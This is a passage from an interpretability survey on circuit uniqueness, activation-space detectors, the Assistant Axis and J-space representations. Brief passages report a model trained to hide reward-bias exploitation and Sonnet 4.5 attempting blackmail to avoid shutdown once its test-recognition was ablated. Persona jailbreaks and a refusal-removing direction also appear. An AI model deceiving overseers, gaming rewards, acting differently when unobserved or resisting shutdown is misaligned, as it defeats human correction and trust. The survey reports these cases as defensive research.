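The Docstring task is a partial exception. A small transformer without MLP layers predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, choosing from 14 candidates, and it is wrong on 35% of the prompts. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the successes, so it did slightly better on errors. Under resampling, both figures were 66.3%. However, a small gap between successes and errors can be misleading. Resampling reduced the manual circuit's gap from 41 points to 8, but mainly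 because agreement on successes dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%.

The rarity of errors during the search only partly explains why circuits match the model's errors less often than its successes. In one of the science tasks, 38% of the search examples were errors, but a circuit with 1% of the edges still matched only 54.4% of the model's wrong choices, compared with 80.3% of its correct ones. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the ACDC search for indirect objects with half of the total weight on errors. Under mean ablation, average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on successes fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. With a search set of 500 errors and 500 successes, agreement was 44.2% on errors and 91.4% on successes.

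Reproducing more of the model's errors does not prove that a circuit captures the mechanism better. When Zhang and colleagues took the replacement activations from prompts on which the model errs, the indirect-object circuits reproduced more errors. But adding a constant to the subject's score reproduced at least as many, and reduced agreement on successes by about the same amount. A constant cannot explain why the model fails on one prompt and not another.

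## How many circuits fit the same behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the same test of faithfulness, but researchers still speak of "the" indirect-object circuit, as if the behaviour had exactly one. Checking directly whether a circuit is the only one that passes means trying every possible circuit, which is feasible only in a very small network.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks that compute logic gates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They define an explanation as an algorithm built from simpler gates, together with a mapping that locates each gate in the network. Two explanations conflict if their algorithms differ, or if they locate the same algorithm in different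 places.

Several algorithms compute XOR. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both hold. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either holds. The two algorithms always give the same output, but they compute different intermediate values. When both inputs are 0, "not both" is 1, whereas both intermediate values in the second algorithm are 0.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running subgraphs of the network with everything else deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fit the activations of each circuit's neurons. A neuron can fit more than one gate. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if every value above 0.25 counts as "on", but "A and B" if only values above 0.75 do. The gates assigned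 to later neurons must then fit this choice. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The researchers also searched in the opposite order, starting from the two algorithms above and looking for neurons that might carry out their steps. They tested each candidate mapping with interchange interventions, and 159 passed every one, including some for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on a causal test did not show which of the two incompatible algorithms the network uses.

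In the toy network with two hidden units, an intervention was enough to tell y = a from y = b because the hypothesis specified which unit to change. Here, however, the researchers could also choose which neurons represent a step and which activations count as 0 or 1, so incompatible hypotheses can pass the same test.

Both counts grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one mapping. If anything, the circuit counts are too low, because the search skipped circuits that keep 70% or more of the network. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

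Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. A language model does far more than compute one gate, so it may have fewer alternative explanations than these networks. But the one larger network that Méloux and colleagues examined, which tells handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone, each of which could complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

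### Adding stricter tests

The figure of 85 is partly due to a lenient test, which only required each circuit to give the right answers. In a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the fourth of which is *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, researchers applied stricter tests to every subcircuit of another small XOR network. They grouped subcircuits that keep the same neurons and used the one with the most connections to represent each group.

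They began by observing inputs and outputs, and found that several subcircuits gave the right output for all four inputs. Adding noise to the inputs, or using inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10), did not clearly separate the best two, numbered 34 and 44. In a second network, trained without noise, one subcircuit did better on noisy inputs and another on distant inputs.

Next they changed the activations of individual neurons. When they set neurons inside the subcircuit to ordinary values, subcircuit 34 matched the full network's output slightly more closely than subcircuit 44 did. Extreme values were less informative, because the neurons saturate and most subcircuits passed. Changing neurons outside the subcircuit should leave the behaviour intact, and it did for both candidates when the values were ordinary. With extreme values every subcircuit failed, so the excluded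 neurons can still affect the output.

Exchanging activations between a run on a clean input and a run on a corrupted one separated the subcircuits most clearly. Putting a subcircuit's clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient for the right answer, and the reverse exchange tests whether it is necessary. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on both tests. The researchers then exchanged the activations of the rest of the network. If clean activations there restore the right answer, the subcircuit is incomplete, and if corrupted ones destroy it, the subcircuit depends on parts it leaves out. Only number 34 had the highest score on both of these tests. But versions of number 34 with different connections all scored the same, so the tests identified a set of neurons but not how they connect. The result also comes from a single network and four inputs.

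### Different circuits in one language model

Nobody can list all the circuits of a language model, but researchers can repeat the search for a circuit with different inputs and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C, the model should predict D. The words are random, so changing them doesn't change the task.

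The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data and added a control group drawn from all four. For each of five models and each group, they ran the ACDC search three times, with fresh sequences each time, which gave 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same band had on average 38.5% of their combined edges in common, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands. In all five models the difference was statistically distinguishable from zero but small, at most 3.2 percentage points. Most of the variation between circuits therefore appears even when the band stays the same, so low overlap between bands is not by itself evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

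Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that the circuits implement one computation, and they call the apparent difference phantom specialization. Their main test concerns edges that the search selected for only one group of words. They started with the edges common to all five groups, added the edges specific to one group $b$, and measured how much accuracy rose on that group ($\Delta_b$) and on each other group $b'$ ($\Delta_{b \to b'}$). They then computed the transfer efficiency

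$$\mathrm{TE}(b) = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_{b \to b'} \text{ over the other groups}}{\Delta_b}$$

which would be far below 1 if those edges did something that only group $b$ needs. It ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. Edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. They were also unstable: only 1–2% of them appeared in all three repetitions, compared with 57–82% of the edges common to all groups.

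Other evidence supports this conclusion. In the four larger models, the edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Interchange interventions also indicated that activations from one frequency band can replace those from another. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuits in those six differed in function as well as structure.

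However, edges specific to a group helped slightly more on that group, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage almost disappeared under zero ablation, but that comparison is less informative because zero ablation also removed most of the larger models' accuracy. Circuits also transferred better in one direction. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, where those circuits were not consistently larger, the direction reversed in four of the five models, which supports their explanation. Because they made one decision per edge for all token positions, they could not detect computations that differ only at particular positions.

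The comparison also depends on scoring only the edges the search selected. When the researchers instead kept every outgoing edge of each selected component, accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points, so a circuit scored this way can look faithful because of connections that aren't in it.

### Different circuits in equally accurate models

The Pythia circuits came from the same model, but separately trained models can reach the same accuracy and still differ inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd. Each network read the sequence one item at a time and carried the values of six hidden units from each step to the next. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

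To find out which units carry that information, He and colleagues ran a network on two different three-digit beginnings. They copied the values of some hidden units from the second run into the first, then fed the network a common ending. The swap succeeded if the output was right for the second beginning followed by that ending. With 512 combinations of beginnings and endings, they could compute the success rate of every set of units exactly. They defined the circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold τ. At τ = 0.9, the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

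They ran a similar test on indirect objects with GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. They replaced the outputs of some attention heads at the last token with outputs from a prompt in which the other name repeats, and checked whether the model then preferred the other name. At a threshold of 0.9, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each seed model needs two. The seed models differ in circuit size only at 0.95, where some need two heads and others need three.

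Circuit size therefore depends partly on where the researcher sets the threshold. In one of the seed models, the size at a threshold of 0.95 went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%. The size changed only because the success rate of the best pair crossed the threshold. A difference in size also doesn't show that two networks use different algorithms, because two units in one network may carry the same information as three in another.

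In each seed model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed at 0.9. Looking for the smallest set that passes a demanding intervention can therefore give a unique answer, even if many larger sets also pass. But this is narrower than looking for a circuit, because those two heads carry the answer at the last token, while the manual indirect-object circuit also covers earlier steps at other positions.

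### What it costs to certify a claim

Researchers can rarely compute success rates over every possible input, so they estimate them from a sample of prompts. He et al. checked how often this goes wrong when one measures every candidate set and compares the best result with the threshold. Claims that were false by half a percentage point passed this test 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

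They also derived a minimum cost for tests that endorse a false claim with probability at most α. If the test is sure to endorse the claim when it is true, it needs on average at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. Here $D^*$ is the information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. Its full definition is

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'})$$

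where $\theta$ is the true mechanism, $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms that falsify the claim, and $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on experiment $a$. $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of that experiment's outcomes under $\theta$. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how strongly an average outcome favours the true mechanism over the rival. The maximum means that the researcher divides the trials so as to exclude the hardest rival as quickly as possible.

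Intuitively, the bound is the number of trials needed for the evidence to reach odds of 20 to 1 when α = 0.05. Each trial adds $D^*$ to the log odds on average, so this takes about $(\log 20)/D^*$ trials.

As a simplified case, take one set of heads and the claim that its swaps succeed more than 90% of the time. The nearest mechanism that falsifies the claim succeeds exactly 90% of the time. If the true success rate is $p$, then

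$$D^* = p \ln\frac{p}{0.90} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.10}$$

For p = 0.95 this comes to 0.0514 − 0.0347 = 0.0167. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the minimum is about 180 interventions.

| True success rate | D* | Minimum number of interventions (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0713 | about 42 |
| 0.95 | 0.0167 | about 180 |
| 0.92 | 0.0024 | about 1,260 |
| 0.91 | 0.00057 | about 5,230 |

The gap to the threshold is a fifth as large at 0.91 as at 0.95, and the minimum number of interventions is about 29 times higher. Close to the threshold, this minimum grows as the inverse square of the gap. In the audits that He and colleagues ran on recurrent networks and GPT-2 models, their tests needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

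$D^*$ can also be zero, and then no amount of data is enough. For example, if researchers can only observe ordinary runs of the network with two hidden units, $D^*$ is zero for the claim that $a$ feeds the output.

He and colleagues then audited seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They tested 223 claims of the form "at most k heads suffice" and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. They had registered in advance a predicted range for the number of interventions each claim would need, and 89% of the actual numbers fell within their predicted ranges.

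A certificate of this kind shows that some sufficient set exists, but there may be many others. Showing that no smaller set suffices takes many more interventions, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. This took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads of a model and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all its pairs. With both results, the researcher knows the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. Recalling a country's capital takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 but exactly three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three versions answer at least 99.9% of the questions correctly. Even then, the researcher doesn't know how many sets of that size would work. Similarly, He and colleagues certified in five models that removing some direction in activation space largely stops refusals of harmful requests, but other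 directions might do so as well.

### When different circuits count as one explanation

Even so, several circuits may amount to a single explanation when described in less detail. For example, two circuits with different redundant edges could both copy an earlier word by the same steps. Méloux and colleagues add that someone who only needs to predict or control the behaviour may not care which valid explanation they have. Treating circuits as equivalent still requires a rule for which differences to ignore.

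Parts of circuits that look alike can have different effects, so their descriptions are not enough to match them between circuits. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two transcoder features that are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green, favour green-related words in the output, and are active on the same token of the prompt. Inhibiting the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second changes nothing. The first leads to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The second leads to features for the numerical colour codes used in programming, and inhibiting it does change the answer when the question asks for the code for green.

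To test how well descriptions predict such effects, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked a language model, Opus 4.7, to rank the features by how likely each was to change the answer, and scored the rank of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given the texts that most strongly activate each feature. Adding the features' downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the output words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. The researchers tested few groups and chose them because their features looked alike, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often descriptions mislead in general.

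*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good description of when a feature is active is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding whether two interpretations are equivalent without relying on descriptions. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, which are the models that an interpretation correctly describes at a chosen level of detail. The paper also defines degrees of equivalence, using a distance $d_{\text{interp}}$ between the two sets of implementations.

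Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva relate this distance to one that researchers can measure. For two models, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the error that remains when a linear map predicts each model's activations from the other's. Under some assumptions about how activations relate to circuits, they prove bounds of the form

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - s}{L + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; d_{\text{repr}} + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + s'$$

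The terms $s$ and $s'$ combine approximation errors and the difference between the models' outputs. $L$ limits how much a change in the circuit can change the activations, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be. The left side implies that similar activations are necessary for the interpretations to be nearly equivalent. The right side implies that similar activations are sufficient if the other terms are small.

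The κ terms grow as the interpretation gets coarser, since a vaguer description fits a wider range of models. The coarsest interpretation specifies only inputs and outputs, so it fits every circuit with the right outputs, and the 85 XOR circuits become one explanation. At the level of logic gates, the two XOR algorithms remain different. Whether two circuits are equivalent therefore depends on the level of detail chosen.

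To compare two models, Sun and Toneva create variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variants than the other model's are. The resulting score, congruity, is 1 if this check cannot distinguish the models and 0 if it always can. They first tried it on transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 versions of each. Versions of the same solution had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely the methods are related.

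Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva could not explain. The method also depends on the circuits it starts from. The manual indirect-object circuit, for example, omits components that matter for many of GPT-2's errors. When a circuit omits such components, altering components outside it may change the mechanism, and the variants would then no longer share an interpretation with the original.

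## Describing the region a model's activations occupy

A claim about a region doesn't depend on which of several circuits is correct. But researchers must make several choices to identify a region, and a poor choice can produce a region that corresponds to something other than the behaviour.

### From examples to a threshold

Suppose a chat model sometimes answers as a fictional character instead of as itself. Researchers first collect answers that show this behaviour and answers that don't, keeping the two sets otherwise as similar as possible. If the in-character answers are all about pirates and the others are all about tax, the activations may differ because of the subject. Someone also has to label the answers, and labelling mistakes cause errors in the description of the region.

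The next choice is the layer, the token positions and the space (raw activations, learned features or graph statistics). Activations in the first layers mostly reflect the current word and those in the last layers mostly reflect the next word, so a property of the whole answer is easier to find in the middle layers. Averaging over all the tokens of an answer works well for a property that lasts throughout it, such as a character's voice, but dilutes one that appears at a single word.

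The researchers then summarise the two groups so that each run gets a score, and the region consists of the activations that score above a threshold. A higher threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more cases. The researchers need three separate sets of data to fit the summary, to choose the layer and threshold, and to measure the result, because trying 80 layers and reporting the best score on the same examples makes almost any signature look good.

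A common measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the probability that a random case with the behaviour scores higher than a random case without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so anyone using the detector also needs its false-alarm rate and the share of cases with the behaviour that it catches at the chosen threshold. The last step is to repeat the measurement on shifted data, such as new subjects or prompts that someone else wrote.

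### Ways to summarise the region

The simplest summary is the difference of means,

$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average activation with the behaviour and $\mu_0$ the average without it. The score of an activation $h$ is its projection on $v$, which is $v \cdot h$ divided by the length of $v$. Since it requires only two averages, this summary works with few examples and many dimensions. It ignores how widely the activations spread in each direction.

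Principal components describe the spread of the activations. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. Computing them requires no labels, so they suit a first look at data when nobody knows which differences matter. But the largest variation may be unrelated to the behaviour being explained.

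A linear probe, such as a logistic regression, fits the weights $w$ in a score $w \cdot h + b$ to predict the labels as well as possible. It suits someone who has many labelled examples and wants the most accurate prediction.

The Mahalanobis distance needs examples of only one group. With $\mu$ as that group's mean and $\Sigma$ as its covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and together, it is

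$$d^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

In a two-dimensional dataset with mean 0, variances 4 and 0.25, and no correlation, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances $d^2$ are $4/4 = 1$ and $4/0.25 = 16$, so their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. If the data follow a normal distribution, about 61% of points have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 0), but only about one in 3,000 has a larger one than (0, 2).

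This distance is useful when researchers have many ordinary runs but few examples of the behaviour that worries them. But it flags anything unusual, including a harmless prompt in a rare language. It also needs a lot of data. For activations of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-2-7B, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 4,096 or fewer examples has no inverse. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping only a few principal components or by adding a small constant to every variance.

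The choice of summary can greatly change the resulting direction. Suppose that runs without the behaviour are centred on (0, 0) and runs with it on (2, 1), and that both groups are normally distributed with the same variances as before, 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. The first principal component of either group is the horizontal axis, while the difference of means is (2, 1). The best linear probe divides each component of that difference by its variance, so its direction is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4).

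| Summary | Direction | Gap between group means | Standard deviation | AUROC | Cases caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 26% |
| Difference of means | (2, 1) | 5 | 4.03 | 0.81 | 34% |
| Best linear probe | (0.5, 4) | 5 | 2.24 | 0.94 | 72% |

(The gaps and standard deviations are for the score before dividing by the length of the direction, which doesn't affect the last two columns.)

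The probe does better because it relies mainly on the vertical direction, where the means are closer together but the points hardly vary. Even so, most of its flags would be false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour occurred in 100 of 10,000 runs, the probe would catch 72 of those and also flag 495 ordinary runs.

The probe's advantage depends on knowing the variances. When researchers estimate them from data, a probe can fail in the same way as the birth-year probes that Emneby and colleagues fitted. The difference of means doesn't divide by a variance, so it avoids this failure, but it is somewhat less accurate.

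### The default persona of a chat model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the region that corresponds to the helpful assistant a chat model is trained to be. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, with the help of another language model, along with five prompts telling a model to play each role. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. Each model also gave 1,200 answers as itself, either without instructions or with a prompt such as "Respond as yourself".

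A language model judged whether each answer was fully in character, somewhat in character or not at all. The researchers dropped the answers that were not in character and averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the rest. Each role became one point, or two if it had enough answers that were fully in character and enough that were somewhat in character. This gave 377 to 463 points per model. Lu and colleagues call the space defined by the principal components of these points persona space. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles.

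The leading component had characters such as the bard and the ghost at one end and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant at the other. The roles' positions along it were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between each pair. The default answers were close to the consultant's end, 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the next nine components, they were 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end. The leading component therefore seems to measure how closely a persona resembles the default assistant.

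For most of their experiments, the researchers instead used a difference of means, the average default answer minus the average of the fully in-character roles, which they called the Assistant Axis. In each model's middle layer, its cosine similarity with the leading component was above 0.71, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. They recommend the difference of means to anyone repeating the work because the leading component may not have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default answers did not lie at either end of the leading component.

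The findings so far are correlational, and so are those on what Lu and colleagues call persona drift, in which a model slips out of its usual character. They had three other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each subject and pair of models. Conversations about code stayed near the assistant end of the axis. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved away from it in all three models, whichever model played the user. Because Lu and colleagues measured drift by position on the axis, these results can't show whether a low position goes with worse behaviour.

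To test that separately, the researchers had a model answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and recorded its position on the axis. They then asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Across 2,750 openings, each followed by 440 harmful questions, models further from the assistant end tended to give more harmful answers. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the role. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis is therefore better for identifying conversations that are probably safe than for predicting which of the others will lead to harm.

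Lu and colleagues also intervened on the models by changing activations along the axis. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models claim more often to be someone else, and Qwen invented birthplaces and years of work experience. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks tested here assigned the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful request, and they succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without any intervention.

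A constant push also affects conversations in which nothing is wrong. The researchers therefore tried activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a minimum $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of $h$ on it. If $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and $h$ does not change. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which is about where the average default answer lies. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and did not report capping results for Gemma.

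Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The two models did about as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved a score. The researchers picked the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Because 65% or more of the answers were harmful before capping, at least a quarter were still harmful afterwards.

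They then replayed several conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages but with the cap in place. In one, Llama had originally encouraged a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, its reply identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These replays tested the cap on new material, but there were only a few of them.

The interventions show that the direction affects behaviour, but they don't identify the components that write to it or read from it.

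### Representations a model can put into words

A region need not start from examples of a behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, defined one by what activations tend to make a model say. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's activation at the same or a later token, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

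$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that converts the final activation into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, which the researchers call a J-lens vector. A large projection on the vector for "spider" means that the activation, on average across contexts, tends to push the model toward saying "spider" at some point, even if the word never appears in this answer.

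The region they define, the J-space, contains every weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors (usually at most 25) with no negative weights. It isn't a linear subspace. There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so without the limit the sums could fill the whole space. For example, combinations of three arrows in a plane can reach any point of the plane, but if only one arrow is allowed at a time, the reachable points form three rays from the origin. With a limit of $k$ vectors, the reachable points form cones of up to $k$ dimensions.

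Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the layers between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once. The J-space part of the activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variance, beyond what random directions would explain.

That small part has a large effect on the model's answers. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the vector for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activation's components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

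The researchers tested whether any other representation of the concept would have worked as well by building one without the J-lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that imply the same intermediate, subtracted the average over all intermediates, and split the difference into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part carried about 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they also kept the J-space part fixed. A description that ranks directions by variance could therefore leave out most of what the model uses for this kind of reasoning.

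Other results are only correlational. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit biases in the scoring of its answers and to hide this aim. At the start of its answers to ordinary questions, "reward" and "bias" were among its 25 highest-ranked J-lens words. They were never among the top 25 for a model trained without the aim. This is promising for detecting hidden aims, but it doesn't establish that the vectors for those two words drive the hidden behaviour.

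The researchers did intervene in another case, in which Sonnet 4.5 faced a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active in the J-space during the scenario. After the researchers ablated the vectors for these words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The number of runs with attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, so recognising the test had contributed to the model's good behaviour, although it still declined to blackmail the executive in most runs.

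Even defining a region by its effects on the output doesn't show whether the model uses it for a given task. In an experiment with eight passages, the name of a passage's language was active at similar rates in four tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer in only two of them, naming the language and naming an author who wrote in it. The swap had almost no effect on the model's ability to continue the passage in Spanish or to notice a sentence in another language.

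A model can also use information that doesn't appear in its J-space. Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines at about the right width, which requires some count of the characters so far, but no number was active in the J-space unless a question called for one. The lens also has separate directions only for single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated entries. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. A word's absence from the J-space is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

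### What a region can pick up by mistake

Length is an easy confound to overlook. Suppose an activation is the sum of a behaviour part and a length part,

$$h = b\,u + \ell\,w$$

where $b$ is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is the length of the answer in hundreds of tokens, and $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. If answers with the behaviour average 300 tokens and the others 100, the difference of means is $u + 2w$, which is mostly length. Multiplying an activation by this direction gives 6 for an ordinary answer of 300 tokens and only 3 for a 100-token answer that does show the behaviour.

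If the groups had the same average length, the difference of means would be $u$ alone. If researchers can't match the groups, they can compare answers within narrow bands of length and check how well length alone predicts the behaviour. The same controls work for topic. A signature with an AUROC of 0.9 isn't impressive if a list of the words in the prompt predicts the behaviour equally well.

Gurnee and colleagues used a particularly strict form of matching. They gave the model the same passage twice, once after asking it to predict the next word and once after asking it to name a property such as the tense. The word "past" was active on the passage only after the question about when its events took place. Because the passage was identical both times, its topic and length can't explain the difference.

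The matching in the Assistant Axis study is less complete. All the roles answered the same questions, but a bard and a consultant write in very different styles, and the activations were averaged over every token of their answers. Part of the axis may therefore represent literary style. Consistent with this, strong steering away from the assistant end produced mystical, theatrical prose in Llama and Gemma. Comparing harmful and harmless answers by the same character would help separate style from willingness to do harm.

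A probe can also learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Suppose a network stores two bits, A and B, in separate units and never computes whether exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe on those two units can't get all four cases right, but a probe with a hidden layer can, because it computes the exclusive or itself. Its perfect score is therefore not evidence that the network computes the exclusive or.

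Restricting researchers to linear probes helps, but it isn't enough in a large model. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 examples, unless the examples lie in some special arrangement. Testing on held-out data exposes most of this memorisation. A further control is to give each word a random label, keep that label the same in the training and test data, and train an identical probe on these labels. The random labels follow no rule, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. If it does nearly as well as on the real labels, the original score is weak evidence of what the model represents.

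A related problem affects the tuned lens, an older method that trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip to the final answer on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, so a reader would miss that step. They had a similar worry about their own swaps, since the vector for "spider" might already partly encode the answer, "8". To check, they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which is consistent with a separate step before the answer.

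The region can move when the prompts change. Suppose scores on ordinary runs are normally distributed and a threshold gives 5% false alarms. If a new kind of prompt raises all the scores by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%, even though the behaviour occurs just as often. Testing on a random split of the original data won't reveal this, because both halves contain the same kinds of prompt. Researchers need to hold out whole topics, templates or sources and report the false-alarm rate for each.

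A model's position on the Assistant Axis is sensitive to the prompt. Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in position from the meaning of the user's latest message. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures moved them away. An alarm calibrated on conversations about code could therefore go off in many harmless conversations about grief. Testing it on a large set of such conversations, with answers that people have judged appropriate, would show how often that happens.

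## Error signatures taken from attribution graphs

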